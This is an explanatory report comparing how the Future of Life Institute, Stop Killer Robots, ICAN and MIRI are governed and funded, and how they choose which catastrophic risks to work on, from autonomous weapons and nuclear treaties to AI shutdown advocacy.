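# How advocacy groups on autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and AI risk set their priorities

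## The organisations, how they are governed and who pays for them

A small number of non-profit organisations try to persuade governments, companies and the public to ban or restrict technologies that could kill very large numbers of people. Some work on one class of weapon, and others on any global catastrophic risk, meaning a danger that could kill or harm people worldwide or even end humanity. Among the best known are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which concentrates on artificial intelligence; Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons; and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). They differ a good deal in who makes the decisions, and far more in how much money they have.

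An autonomous weapons system, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. A drone that circles over an area and dives at whatever its software classifies as a tank would qualify, but one whose pilot picks the tank would not. Critics worry that the software will misidentify people and that nobody will be held responsible for an unlawful killing, and many of them think a machine should not decide to kill someone even if it does so accurately. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, points out in its *Annual Report 2025* that states still have no agreed definition of these weapons, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty on them.

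Nine states have nuclear weapons. According to ICAN's *Annual Report 2025*, which uses a count by the Federation of American Scientists, they hold 12,241 warheads, and Russia and the United States own about 87% of those. A single warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people. These facts are little disputed, but governments and campaigners disagree about deterrence. Nuclear-armed governments argue that fear of retaliation prevents major war, and campaigners reply that a single failure of deterrence would be catastrophic.

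The danger from advanced AI is harder to define, because its worst effects have not happened. Campaigners are concerned about systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Somebody could use such a system to build weapons or seize power, or its developers could lose control of it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely the extreme outcomes are. The dangers also overlap. Melissa Parke, ICAN's executive director, counts the spread of AI into military systems among the factors that raised nuclear risk in 2025.

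### The treaties they work through

ICAN and Stop Killer Robots both belong to a tradition that its practitioners call humanitarian disarmament. They try to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, even if that upsets the balance between rival arsenals that Cold War arms control mostly aimed to keep. Their models are the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. In each case, a coalition of charities documented the injuries and worked with willing governments to get a ban without waiting for the largest military powers. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

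The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states, is a framework to which members attach protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines and booby-traps or incendiary weapons. In 1995 they added a ban on blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite that precedent. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and hold their next Review Conference there in November 2026. They take decisions by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol. The CCW's advantage is that the major military powers are members, so any rule it adopted would have their agreement.

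The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has a sweeping ban but lacks the powerful states that belong to the CCW, which has no rule on autonomous weapons. Governments adopted the TPNW by a vote in 2017, with the nuclear-armed states absent, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, make, possess, host, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They must also help the victims of past use and testing and clean up contaminated land. At the end of 2025, ICAN counted 74 parties and 25 further signatories. Together they make up just over half the world's states, but include none of the nine nuclear-armed states.

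### A board of five and coalitions of hundreds

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. FLI's tax return for 2024, on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, lists the same five as directors. According to FLI's *Finances* page, staff teams develop policy positions and the five directors make sure that those positions fit the mission.

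The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) structure lets it move quickly. It works on AI, autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and a handful of people can shift money and attention between these areas without approval from member organisations. They can also commit sums that a coalition would take much longer to agree on.

The drawback is that very few people check the decisions. According to its *Financial Statements*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid one director $470,826 through its payroll in 2025 and a second director $333,185 in consulting fees. Two paid directors out of five is a large share, although many non-profits have a paid executive on the board and FLI's conflict-of-interest policy applies to every director. If a disagreement concerns the interests of the two paid directors, the other three outnumber them by only one.

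Stop Killer Robots has a much wider base, with 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025. Non-governmental organisations formed it in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Nine member organisations form a steering committee that sets strategy, guides policy and oversees membership and small grants. They include Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and specialist groups such as Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The coalition has a direct link to the landmine campaign through Mines Action Canada, a member that handled its money and staff for several years. The campaign registered its own Swiss association in 2023, left it dormant through 2024, and began to operate independently in August 2025, based in Geneva.

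ICAN is organised in a similar way but is larger. Campaigners started it in Melbourne in 2007, and it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its work towards the TPNW. It counted 731 partner organisations in 113 countries at the end of 2025. A small association in Geneva does the central work, and an international steering group guides the campaign. ICAN says this group has eleven members but names only ten, one of which left at the end of the year. The Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Latin American human security network SEHLAC help to steer both coalitions, so the two campaigns share some people and presumably some habits.

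The main benefit a coalition gets from all this committee work is local people who can talk to their own governments. Before Ghana ratified the TPNW in September 2025, ICAN's partners there had held a series of events for the officials and others involved. A Geneva office with no Ghanaian members would have struggled to do that, though it is hard to say how much the events sped up the ratification. A coalition can also tell diplomats that it speaks for organisations on every continent, which a group of five founders cannot do.

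However, a coalition of hundreds of organisations needs a demand that all of them can sign. This pushes it towards one clear goal and makes that goal slow to change, although Stop Killer Robots did widen its mandate in 2025. Membership figures can also overstate a coalition's strength, because joining requires little of an organisation and a partner may do no more than lend its name. ICAN's total spending in 2025 was equivalent to about 3,100 Swiss francs per partner.

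### What they spent in 2025

| Organisation | Period | Income | Spending | Support to other organisations | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Full year, audited | $45.4 million | $46.2 million | $26.7 million in grants | Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation |
| ICAN | Full year, preliminary | CHF 2.19 million | CHF 2.29 million | No separate figure | Grants from governments, foundations and others |
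| Stop Killer Robots | August to December only | CHF 1.20 million | CHF 0.48 million | CHF 0.07 million for national programmes | Swiss Philanthropy Foundation |

The Stop Killer Robots figures cover the campaign's first five months as an independent association. Scaling them up to a full year would be misleading, because income arrived well ahead of spending and the campaign ended December with a surplus of about CHF 735,000.

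FLI and ICAN both reported figures for a full year, so their spending can be compared, with some care. ICAN spent about $2.7 million, at $1.20 to the franc, roughly the average rate for 2025. FLI spent about 17 times as much, including $26.7 million in grants. The other $19.5 million, which went on its own staff, campaigns, lawyers, travel and overheads, was about seven times ICAN's spending. The lower ratio is the better guide to what each organisation does itself, but the higher one is the better guide to influence because FLI also has power over who receives its grants.

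Neither ratio compares like with like. FLI spends mostly on AI, so the seven-to-one ratio does not compare the two groups' spending on nuclear weapons. ICAN's partners also have their own staff and budgets, which do not appear in ICAN's accounts.

The gap has also opened quickly. The Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, including $7.3 million on grants, according to its *Audited Financial Statements*. The next year it more than tripled its grants and nearly doubled its other spending. Marketing and communications costs rose from $1.9 million to $5.8 million, about twice what ICAN spent on all its activities.

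### The foundations behind them

Most of the rest of the field depends on grants from a fairly small number of foundations. ICAN acknowledges support from the Ploughshares Fund, an American foundation that specialises in nuclear weapons, and Britain's Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. The Swiss Philanthropy Foundation also supports ICAN, and it channelled most of Stop Killer Robots' funding in 2025. The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was one of the largest funders of nuclear policy work for years before it withdrew.

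On the AI side, the Survival and Flourishing Fund organises applications and evaluations to help donors choose where to give. Its starting money, about $2 million in 2019, came from another non-profit that Jaan Tallinn's donations had financed. Tallinn has been a founder, director and donor of FLI, and also a source of money for other groups in the field. FLI is also a funder, on a scale it could not have afforded before 2021.

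### The Buterin gift

In 2020 FLI spent $468,809 in the whole year. Then it received a very large amount of a cryptocurrency with a dog on it.

According to Fortune (2021), the pseudonymous founder of Shiba Inu coin claimed to have given half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, and said the currency would survive as long as Buterin did not sell them. In May 2021 Buterin started giving them away. He gave a Covid relief fund in India coins equal to a tenth of those available. He also donated to FLI, which describes the gift as unconditional.

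Published figures for the FLI gift range from about $500 million to about $665 million, depending on the date of valuation. Non-profits following American accounting rules record a donated asset at its market value when they receive it, which gives the widely reported figure of $665.8 million. That is nearly all of the $670.5 million in contributions that ProPublica lists for FLI in 2021.

Nobody could have sold that many coins at that price. Fortune reported that the price fell by 33% after the Indian donation, just on the news that Buterin was parting with his coins. FLI recorded a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021. If most of that loss was on the donated coins, as seems likely, they brought in around $540 million. *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group*, in The Block, gives Buterin's rougher estimate that FLI cashed out about $500 million. He had expected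 $10 million to $25 million because so few buyers were trading the coin. On his account, he made FLI one of the richest organisations in the field without intending to.

The next question is where it all went, because at the end of 2025 FLI had total assets of just $5.7 million.

The Future of Life Institute's net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position* and the activity figures published with them. The institute gave away $372.7 million in grants that year and lost $150.8 million on its investments. A large part of the grant money went to closely related organisations.

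Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* profile, on a site that tracks grant-makers, says FLI gave $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the recipients' own filings date them to 2022. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, shows the Future of Life Foundation receiving $25 million that year, and Siviq, which republishes tax returns, shows Lightcone receiving $162.6 million from a related organisation.

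Lightcone had no employees in 2022. Its board consisted of Tegmark, Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn, four of FLI's five directors. Lightcone disclosed on its tax return that its president, Tegmark, and its treasurer, Chita-Tegmark, had a family relationship. At the end of the year it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. It had also put $10 million into a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity whose holder recommends where the money should go.

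Since then the money has gone back to FLI as needed, including $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025, nearly all of FLI's income that year. FLI describes part of the Buterin gift as an endowment, which is fair, though a different legal entity holds it. FLI's balance sheet alone would therefore suggest that it has only about six weeks' spending in hand.

The transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation make up about half of the 2022 grants, and it is unclear where the remaining $185 million or so went. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *2022 Grants* page covers only some of that year's awards to institutions, including those to the Foresight Institute and an AI policy programme at Berkeley, and awards of that sort are unlikely to account for the rest. It is also unclear how long the money will last. Lightcone's holdings at the end of 2022 would cover a little over three years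 of transfers of the 2025 size. Investment gains or money in other related entities could extend that, but FLI does not appear able to keep spending at the 2025 rate indefinitely on Lightcone's money alone.

### Whose money they take

FLI has the strictest published rule on donations of the three organisations. It refuses money from all governments, from Big Tech and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do). It names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples of companies it refuses, although Musk gave the institute its first research money in 2015.

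The case for refusing company money is fairly strong. FLI asks legislators to restrain AI companies, and a company that funded part of its budget could threaten to withdraw the money, or FLI might go easier on it out of gratitude. Even if neither happened, opponents would bring up the funding at hearings. The case for refusing government money is similar but weaker, since a public grant usually comes with published terms and outside scrutiny. Refusing it does leave FLI free to criticise any state, which is useful because it lobbies in Washington, Brussels and the UN.

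One objection to the rule is that it covers companies but not individuals, so a person who got rich from AI shares could presumably still donate. A more serious one is that an organisation that turns away companies and governments has to rely on private wealth, and FLI's auditors note that a single donor provided 99% of its revenue in 2025. That donor is Lightcone, whose board in 2022 was made up entirely of FLI board members. FLI has no major outside funder who could withhold the next grant if they thought the institute had lost its way.

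The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says that Buterin, one of its donors, has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The evidence supports this. The Block reported that he is unhappy with the institute's move from technical work to cultural and political campaigning, and he had to complain in public like anyone else. This makes FLI independent of him, but it also means he cannot do anything about a change of direction he dislikes. Tallinn, by contrast, is a donor who also votes on FLI's decisions. FLI says he votes as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

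ICAN takes government money and discloses it. Its 2025 donors include Austria, Malta and New Zealand, plus the city and canton of Geneva. All three national governments are parties to the TPNW, so they are funding a campaign whose aim they have already legally committed to. Refusing this money would make little sense for ICAN, because only states can join a treaty, ICAN works with friendly governments at every meeting, and its small secretariat would be even smaller without public grants.

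Critics can say that a government-funded campaign partly serves that government's diplomacy, and that ICAN will hesitate to embarrass the Austrian or New Zealand government. Funding from friendly governments may also end after an election. Hesitation is harder to test for, because criticism that ICAN withholds leaves no record. One piece of evidence against it is that ICAN takes money from Geneva's local authorities and still celebrated, in 2025, a popular initiative to force the Swiss federal government to join the TPNW. But the city's mayor had also called on Switzerland to sign, so this did not alienate a funder.

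ICAN lists its donors but does not say how much each one gave, and it identifies two of them only as a "private US foundation" and a "private Geneva-based foundation". Readers therefore cannot tell whether ICAN depends on any of the governments that contribute.

Stop Killer Robots does not list acceptable or unacceptable donors in its annual report. It reports that most of its 2025 money came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which manages funds on behalf of other donors. Using an established intermediary made sense for a campaign that had just set up its own legal entity, because the foundation handles compliance and lets donors stay private if they wish. The drawback is that readers of the report can't tell who the original donors were or check whether any have ties to arms manufacturers, though there is no suggestion that any do. The campaign plans to broaden its donor base in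 2026, which would make a published rule on whose money it accepts more useful.

### The Nya Dagbladet offer

Rules about income do not stop an organisation from giving money to the wrong people. In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo, which investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper.

Tegmark replied that the institute had learned of the newspaper's positions only during due-diligence checks, a few months after the initial offer, and had immediately revoked the grant.

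If that account is accurate, the vetting stopped the grant, but only after the offer had gone out. A newspaper's political line is very easy to find out, and someone could have checked it before then. FLI explained in its reply why the grant did not go ahead, but did not really explain how the proposal got as far as an offer.

FLI's sudden growth is probably part of the reason. In 2021, the year it took in $670.5 million, it reported less than $200,000 in salaries. In 2022 it paid out hundreds of millions in grants with a payroll of about $2 million. The $100,000 offer was less than a thirtieth of one per cent of that year's grants, and could easily have gone through without much attention from anyone senior. The damage to FLI's reputation did not depend on the size of the grant, and journalists were going to write the story whether or not the money was paid.

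Coalitions run a similar risk when they admit members. Stop Killer Robots and ICAN make few grants, but between them they have let about a thousand organisations use their names, and an extremist group among those could embarrass them just as badly. They are protected by having large, cautious organisations with their own reputations to lose on their steering bodies. FLI, by contrast, had five directors and, at the time, a very small staff.

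## Deciding which dangers to work on

Setting a priority means giving something up. If a campaign sends its only two lobbyists to talks on autonomous weapons, it has no lobbyists left for the talks on nuclear weapons. Mission statements rule out much less. Stop Killer Robots writes in its annual report that it wants a world where people work together "to build a better society", a goal that almost any project would fit.

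The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has reversed its priorities while keeping its mission of making the long-term future go well. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, describes the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). The founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. MIRI now wants governments to stop anyone from building such a machine until people know how to do it safely.

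A list of what an organisation has decided not to do is especially informative. In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because other groups do both and neither suits its strengths. It also decided not to try to make its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky more famous, since too much already depends on his time. Human Rights Watch has made a bigger choice. It helps to steer the campaign against autonomous weapons but does not work on nuclear disarmament, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) notes. Human Rights Watch celebrated when ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize, but left the nuclear work to ICAN.

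### How groups choose

Many groups rely on comparative advantage, which means doing what they are good at relative to everyone else in the field. This can justify working on a smaller problem. Treaty lawyers who believe engineered pandemics are the worst danger might still do more good by negotiating weapons treaties than by becoming mediocre virologists. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, makes a related point in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It argues that people who coordinate should spread out over several problems, so each of them should ask where the group needs more people.

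The members of a coalition set its mandate. A director of Stop Killer Robots who wanted to switch to pandemics would have to persuade the members first. This protects the campaign from passing enthusiasms, but it can also block worthwhile changes.

Opportunity also affects which dangers groups work on. News can make politicians willing to listen, as the release of ChatGPT did for groups worried about AI, and a donor can fund work that was previously unaffordable. Taking these opportunities is sensible because they may not come back, but a group that always does so lets journalists or donors set its priorities.

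### The formula

The only rule precise enough to calculate with comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the first version, and 80,000 Hours developed it into a formula:

**Good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness**

- **Scale** is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
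- **Tractability**, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent that resources increase.
- **Neglectedness** is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities, leaving less valuable ones for those who come later. An extra million dollars doubles the funding of a field that spends one million a year, but adds only 0.1% to that of a field that spends a billion.

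Tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it is a forecast. 80,000 Hours used to score it qualitatively, then switched to asking how much of the problem a doubling of resources would solve. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling might cut the damage from an easy problem by 10% to 100%, and from a hard one by only 1%.

Suppose a donor has $1 million and must choose between a campaign on autonomous weapons and one on nuclear weapons. The numbers below are invented. The "units" of good could be lives saved or anything else the donor cares about.

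| Illustrative figures | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving the whole problem | 100 units | 1,000 units |
| Current yearly spending | $5 million | $50 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 20% | 2% |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 1% |
| Share solved by the extra $1 million | 1% | 0.02% |
| **Good done by the extra $1 million** | **1 unit** | **0.2 units** |
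| Same, if doubling solves only 0.5% of the autonomous-weapons problem | 0.1 units | 0.2 units |

With the first set of numbers, the campaign on autonomous weapons scores five times as high as the nuclear campaign. The nuclear problem is ten times as large but gets ten times as much money, so scale and neglectedness cancel out and the result depends only on tractability. If the tractability of autonomous weapons is 0.5% instead of 5%, the nuclear campaign scores twice as high.

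But informed people could easily disagree by that much. An optimist would point to the many governments that say they are ready to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, while a pessimist would point to the CCW's consensus rule, which lets one country block negotiations. I don't know of any measurement that could settle this in advance, and neither ranking would pass 80,000 Hours' test.

Its scores are logarithmic, so a two-point gap means a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, a factor of a hundred.

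### Objections to the formula

Some critics think the formula has one factor too many. The percentage increase in resources appears in both a numerator and a denominator, so it cancels. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore proposes defining tractability as the share of the problem solved per extra dollar and dropping neglectedness as a separate factor. In the example above, the calculation would then start from the row with 1% and 0.02% and give the same answer.

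80,000 Hours says it keeps the factors separate because the good done per dollar is hard to estimate directly, and the individual factors are easier. That seems partly right. A donor can find out roughly what other people spend on nuclear disarmament, but can't look up what the next million dollars will achieve. However, tractability is just as much of a guess when it is estimated separately.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard to solve. 80,000 Hours estimates that ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good guide only when other people have ignored a problem for bad reasons, but it thinks this happens often, especially when the people who would benefit haven't been born yet.

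The assumption of diminishing returns is especially doubtful for treaty campaigns. A campaign that persuades every government but one in a consensus forum still has no treaty, so the money spent winning over the last government achieves more than all the money spent before it. 80,000 Hours handles all-or-nothing outcomes with expected value, counting a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The calculation is sound, but someone still has to estimate the probability of success.

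Narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, because a narrow definition can pick out the most promising part of a broad problem. This is why malaria looks more pressing than global health. "Weapons that hunt people without human approval" would probably score higher than "military uses of AI", so a campaign could move up the ranking, perhaps unintentionally, just by redescribing its work. 80,000 Hours warns about this and recommends defining problems carefully before scoring them.

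Groups disagree more deeply about what to count. 80,000 Hours judges scale mostly by the effect on future generations, so dangers that could end humanity rank higher. Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to a machine deciding to kill someone, however few people it kills. Hine-Wai Loose, who directs the arms-trade campaign Control Arms, told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that people in the worst situations must know that somebody is trying to stop what is happening to them, and she called this a moral obligation. Her reason would hold even if tractability were close to zero. 80,000 Hours replies that people with other values can put their own definition of scale into the formula. But two groups with different definitions will get rankings in different units, and they can't use the formula to decide which group is right.

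80,000 Hours' scores sometimes imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times as good as working on another, but the group doesn't believe differences that large. The formula is most useful for finding out which assumption a decision depends on. In the example, the decision depended on tractability, so the donor would do better to spend a week talking to diplomats than to refine the estimate of scale.

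### The argument for handling the dangers together

The formula gives each danger its own score. Some researchers and funders think this is a mistake, because AI is tying the dangers together.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank founded in 1945 by scientists who had built the atomic bomb, ran an 18-month project on the idea. FLI funded it with a $1.5 million grant, which FAS announced in *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). That is about a fifth of what FLI spent on grants in 2024, though FLI may have spread the payments over more than one year. More than 300 people attended the project's workshops. The final report, *Converging Risks* (2026), came out in May.

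Its argument, together with the version on FLI's *AI Convergence* page, goes roughly like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology that is entering biological research, cyber operations, military decisions and nuclear strategy all at once.
2. The same abilities serve good and bad ends. Software that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset may also make a harmful experiment easier, and software that finds security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.
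3. Risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability multiplied by consequence, and AI may increase all three. It gives attackers new abilities, adds opaque systems in which faults can go unnoticed, and leaves less time to respond.
4. Trouble in one area can spread to another. Hackers could use AI to attack nuclear arsenals, AI-generated disinformation could escalate a nuclear crisis, and AI-assisted surveillance could weaken deterrence.
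5. Policy experts have mostly studied each technology in isolation, so they are likely to miss these links.
6. Governments, and the groups that advise them, should therefore handle the dangers together.

Because the third step multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, total risk would rise by 73% if AI raised each of them by 20% (an invented figure). But FAS offers the equation as a way to organise the analysis, and nobody has measured the three quantities. FAS also accepts that threat and vulnerability may become hard to tell apart if people lose control of a powerful AI system, in which case it makes less sense to multiply them as separate quantities.

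*Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), by the Swedish organisation Global Challenges Foundation, provides independent support for the fifth step. It observes that international talks on nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space are still largely separate, and that work on new technology and nuclear weapons has concentrated on AI in nuclear command systems. The foundation is more worried about the mixing of conventional and nuclear missions, and about conflicts that spread from one domain to another.

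Somebody needs to study how dangers interact, but it doesn't follow that every organisation should work on all of them. Smoking and asbestos make each other's effects on the lungs worse, for example, yet governments regulate them with separate laws. FAS itself mostly addressed the overlaps one at a time. Its *Global Risk* page lists separate memos on AI and nuclear command, military integration, biology and cyber operations.

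Which dangers matter most also depends on what sort of technology AI turns out to be. FAS describes three camps. People who think AI is mostly hype worry about fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. Those who expect a powerful but normal technology worry about brittle systems and about new abilities reaching more people. The third camp expects AI to become autonomous and perhaps superhuman, and worries about losing control of it. FAS works mainly with the assumptions of the second and third camps, on the grounds that they make global risks easiest to see. The case for convergence would look much weaker to someone in the first camp.

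FAS recommends more technical expertise in government and five sets of measures: better testing, controls on models and access to them, stricter approval for high-risk uses, support that favors defenders over attackers, and preparation for failures. These are mostly AI policies, which might stop AI from making a nuclear crisis worse but wouldn't remove any warheads.

FLI argues for convergence itself and its staff worked with FAS on the project, so it was not a neutral funder. FAS states that the views in the report are the authors' own, and there is no sign that FLI dictated them. Still, the project could not really have shown the idea to be wrong. In a retrospective on the project, an FAS staff member with a background in nuclear non-proliferation describes starting out with nuclear weapons in mind as the main existential risk and ending up more interested in the connections between risks.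 That is a real change of mind, but it is only one person's, and the account was published by the organisation that ran the workshops.

The overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may no longer be very neglected. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a sceptical essay in AI Frontiers, refers to scores of research projects on whether AI would be prone to nuclear war. It names FLI, the MacArthur Foundation, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense among the funders of such work.

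### The argument for a single demand

MIRI, by contrast, works on only one danger. It wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems) worldwide.

In its communications strategy, MIRI says it believes that nothing short of a shutdown will prevent a future AI system from destroying humanity. Because politicians usually trade concessions, it expects a bill meant to keep people alive to end up as an ineffective compromise. It thinks they will pass a strong enough law only if they understand the danger, and that a diplomatic message won't make them understand it. MIRI also claims that people at other organisations agree with it in private but soften the message in public, which leaves room for a group that is willing to be blunt.

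The case for holding out for one demand depends on the claim that half measures are nearly worthless. Anyone who thinks a modest law would reduce the risk somewhat should be willing to bargain. Even MIRI has a second, "less dramatic request", which asks governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development later if they decide to.

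Relying on a single message is also risky if events seem to contradict it. One commenter on Bourgon's strategy update worried that MIRI could lose credibility if it kept insisting that AI is very hard to make safe and researchers then appeared to make progress. The commenter feared that nobody might listen when MIRI then turned to other arguments. Someone replied that MIRI already makes other arguments, and that it should state this one anyway because it believes it.

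The weapons coalitions have a more ordinary case for focusing on one demand, and it holds even if half measures have some value. A government either joins the TPNW or it doesn't, so ICAN can count its successes. Hundreds of member organisations can also make the same request in their own capitals without a long briefing. Getting them all to ask for a government foundation and five sets of measures would be much harder.

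On balance, the convergence argument is a good reason for think tanks and funders to consider several dangers together, but a much weaker reason for a campaign to add demands. Each new demand gives governments something easier to agree to instead, and campaign members may disagree about it.

### Stop Killer Robots widens its mandate

Stop Killer Robots worked only on autonomous weapons until 2025, when it widened its work to include AI-enabled targeting, decision-support systems and, more broadly, what it calls the automation of harm by armed actors. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends a target or an action, but a person makes the final decision. It therefore falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the person approves each recommendation after a few seconds.

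Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director in January 2025, gives the reasons in the annual report. She says the technology has advanced very quickly and the lack of rules already contributes to serious harm to civilians. She also thinks work on related norms can put pressure on the treaty talks.

The campaign calls the wider problem the "pipeline of harm". It starts with collecting personal data without informed consent. The next stages are misusing the data to control people and feeding it into algorithms that can end up selecting individuals as targets. Autonomous weapons are only the last stage. This is also a convergence argument, but it links civilian and military uses of AI instead of AI and other weapons.

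There is a good case for the change, because a treaty limited to autonomous weapons could succeed completely and still leave armies free to use software that recommends targets faster than anyone can check them. The campaign has also stayed fairly focused. Its main goal is still a treaty on autonomous weapons, and van Rooijen says it does not aim to be the expert on every stage of the pipeline.

The annual report describes new work with investors and new attention to data and surveillance, but it doesn't mention anything the campaign stopped doing to make room for them. The secretariat is small, so some work will presumably get less time. The change may also worry governments that support a treaty on autonomous weapons but buy decision-support software for their own armies.

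### MIRI gives up on research as its main hope

MIRI's change was much sharper. For most of its history it concentrated on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. Before that change, it had spent about 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in existential risk, moved to mathematical foundations in 2013, and started a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that the 2017 programme had largely failed.

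In 2023 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier development. MIRI had revised its view of how tractable these two ways of reducing the danger were, but its estimate of the danger's scale had hardly changed.

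Bourgon's evidence for the new hope is mostly how people reacted. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom. These reactions show that politicians had become willing to talk about the danger, but they are weaker evidence that politicians would ban anything. Bourgon concedes that policy work is "very unlikely to save us", but he thinks the alternatives are even less likely to.

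Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was the organization's comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation. Some outsiders also objected, including a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

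Unlike Stop Killer Robots, MIRI cut back existing work. A member of its communications team later wrote that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI also carried out a large part of its new 2024 strategy, which proposed a short book for general readers. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

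### FLI comes to see other dangers through AI

The shift at FLI is more gradual and harder to date. FLI still works on nuclear and biological dangers but now tends to present them as dangers that AI makes worse. Its convergence page gives American policymakers separate recommendations on AI and nuclear weapons, AI and chemical and biological weapons, and AI and cybersecurity. When the FAS project ended in May 2026, the press release called FLI "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", a description that omits nuclear disarmament.

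FLI's stated reason is that AI is uniquely able to combine with other technologies and amplify their risks. Comparative advantage would be an equally good reason, since FLI is best known for its work on AI, and Open Philanthropy had doubts about its work in other fields. It is unclear how much money and staff time FLI moved when it changed its language. If the new framing does guide FLI's choices, the work most likely to receive less support is on nuclear or biological dangers that would exist without AI, such as the size of nuclear arsenals.

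### Campaigning in hostile politics

Humanitarian disarmament groups have had to reconsider their priorities because of several setbacks. In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. All five cited national security. Funding for humanitarian organisations fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025. Campaigners also found it harder to get American visas, and so to attend UN meetings in New York.

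For the Harvard clinic's guide, Bonnie Docherty and her student Victoria Yusupov interviewed fourteen campaigners about how to respond. Three were from Stop Killer Robots (van Rooijen, Isabelle Jones and Elizabeth Minor), two from ICAN (Alicia Sanders-Zakre and Susi Snyder) and two from Mines Action Canada (Erin Hunt and the retired director, Paul Hannon). The other seven were Loose of Control Arms, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion, Rasmus Sandvoll Weschke of Norwegian People's Aid, Camilo Serna of the Colombian landmine campaign, Ayman Sorour of the organisation PROTECTION, and Jeff Abramson of the Center for International Policy.

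All of them still valued the humanitarian approach, which is not surprising given their jobs. Docherty, who has been a senior arms adviser at Human Rights Watch, is an insider too. Nobody interviewed the officials who took their countries out of the Mine Ban Treaty. The guide is therefore good evidence of what leading campaigners think, but not much evidence of what works.

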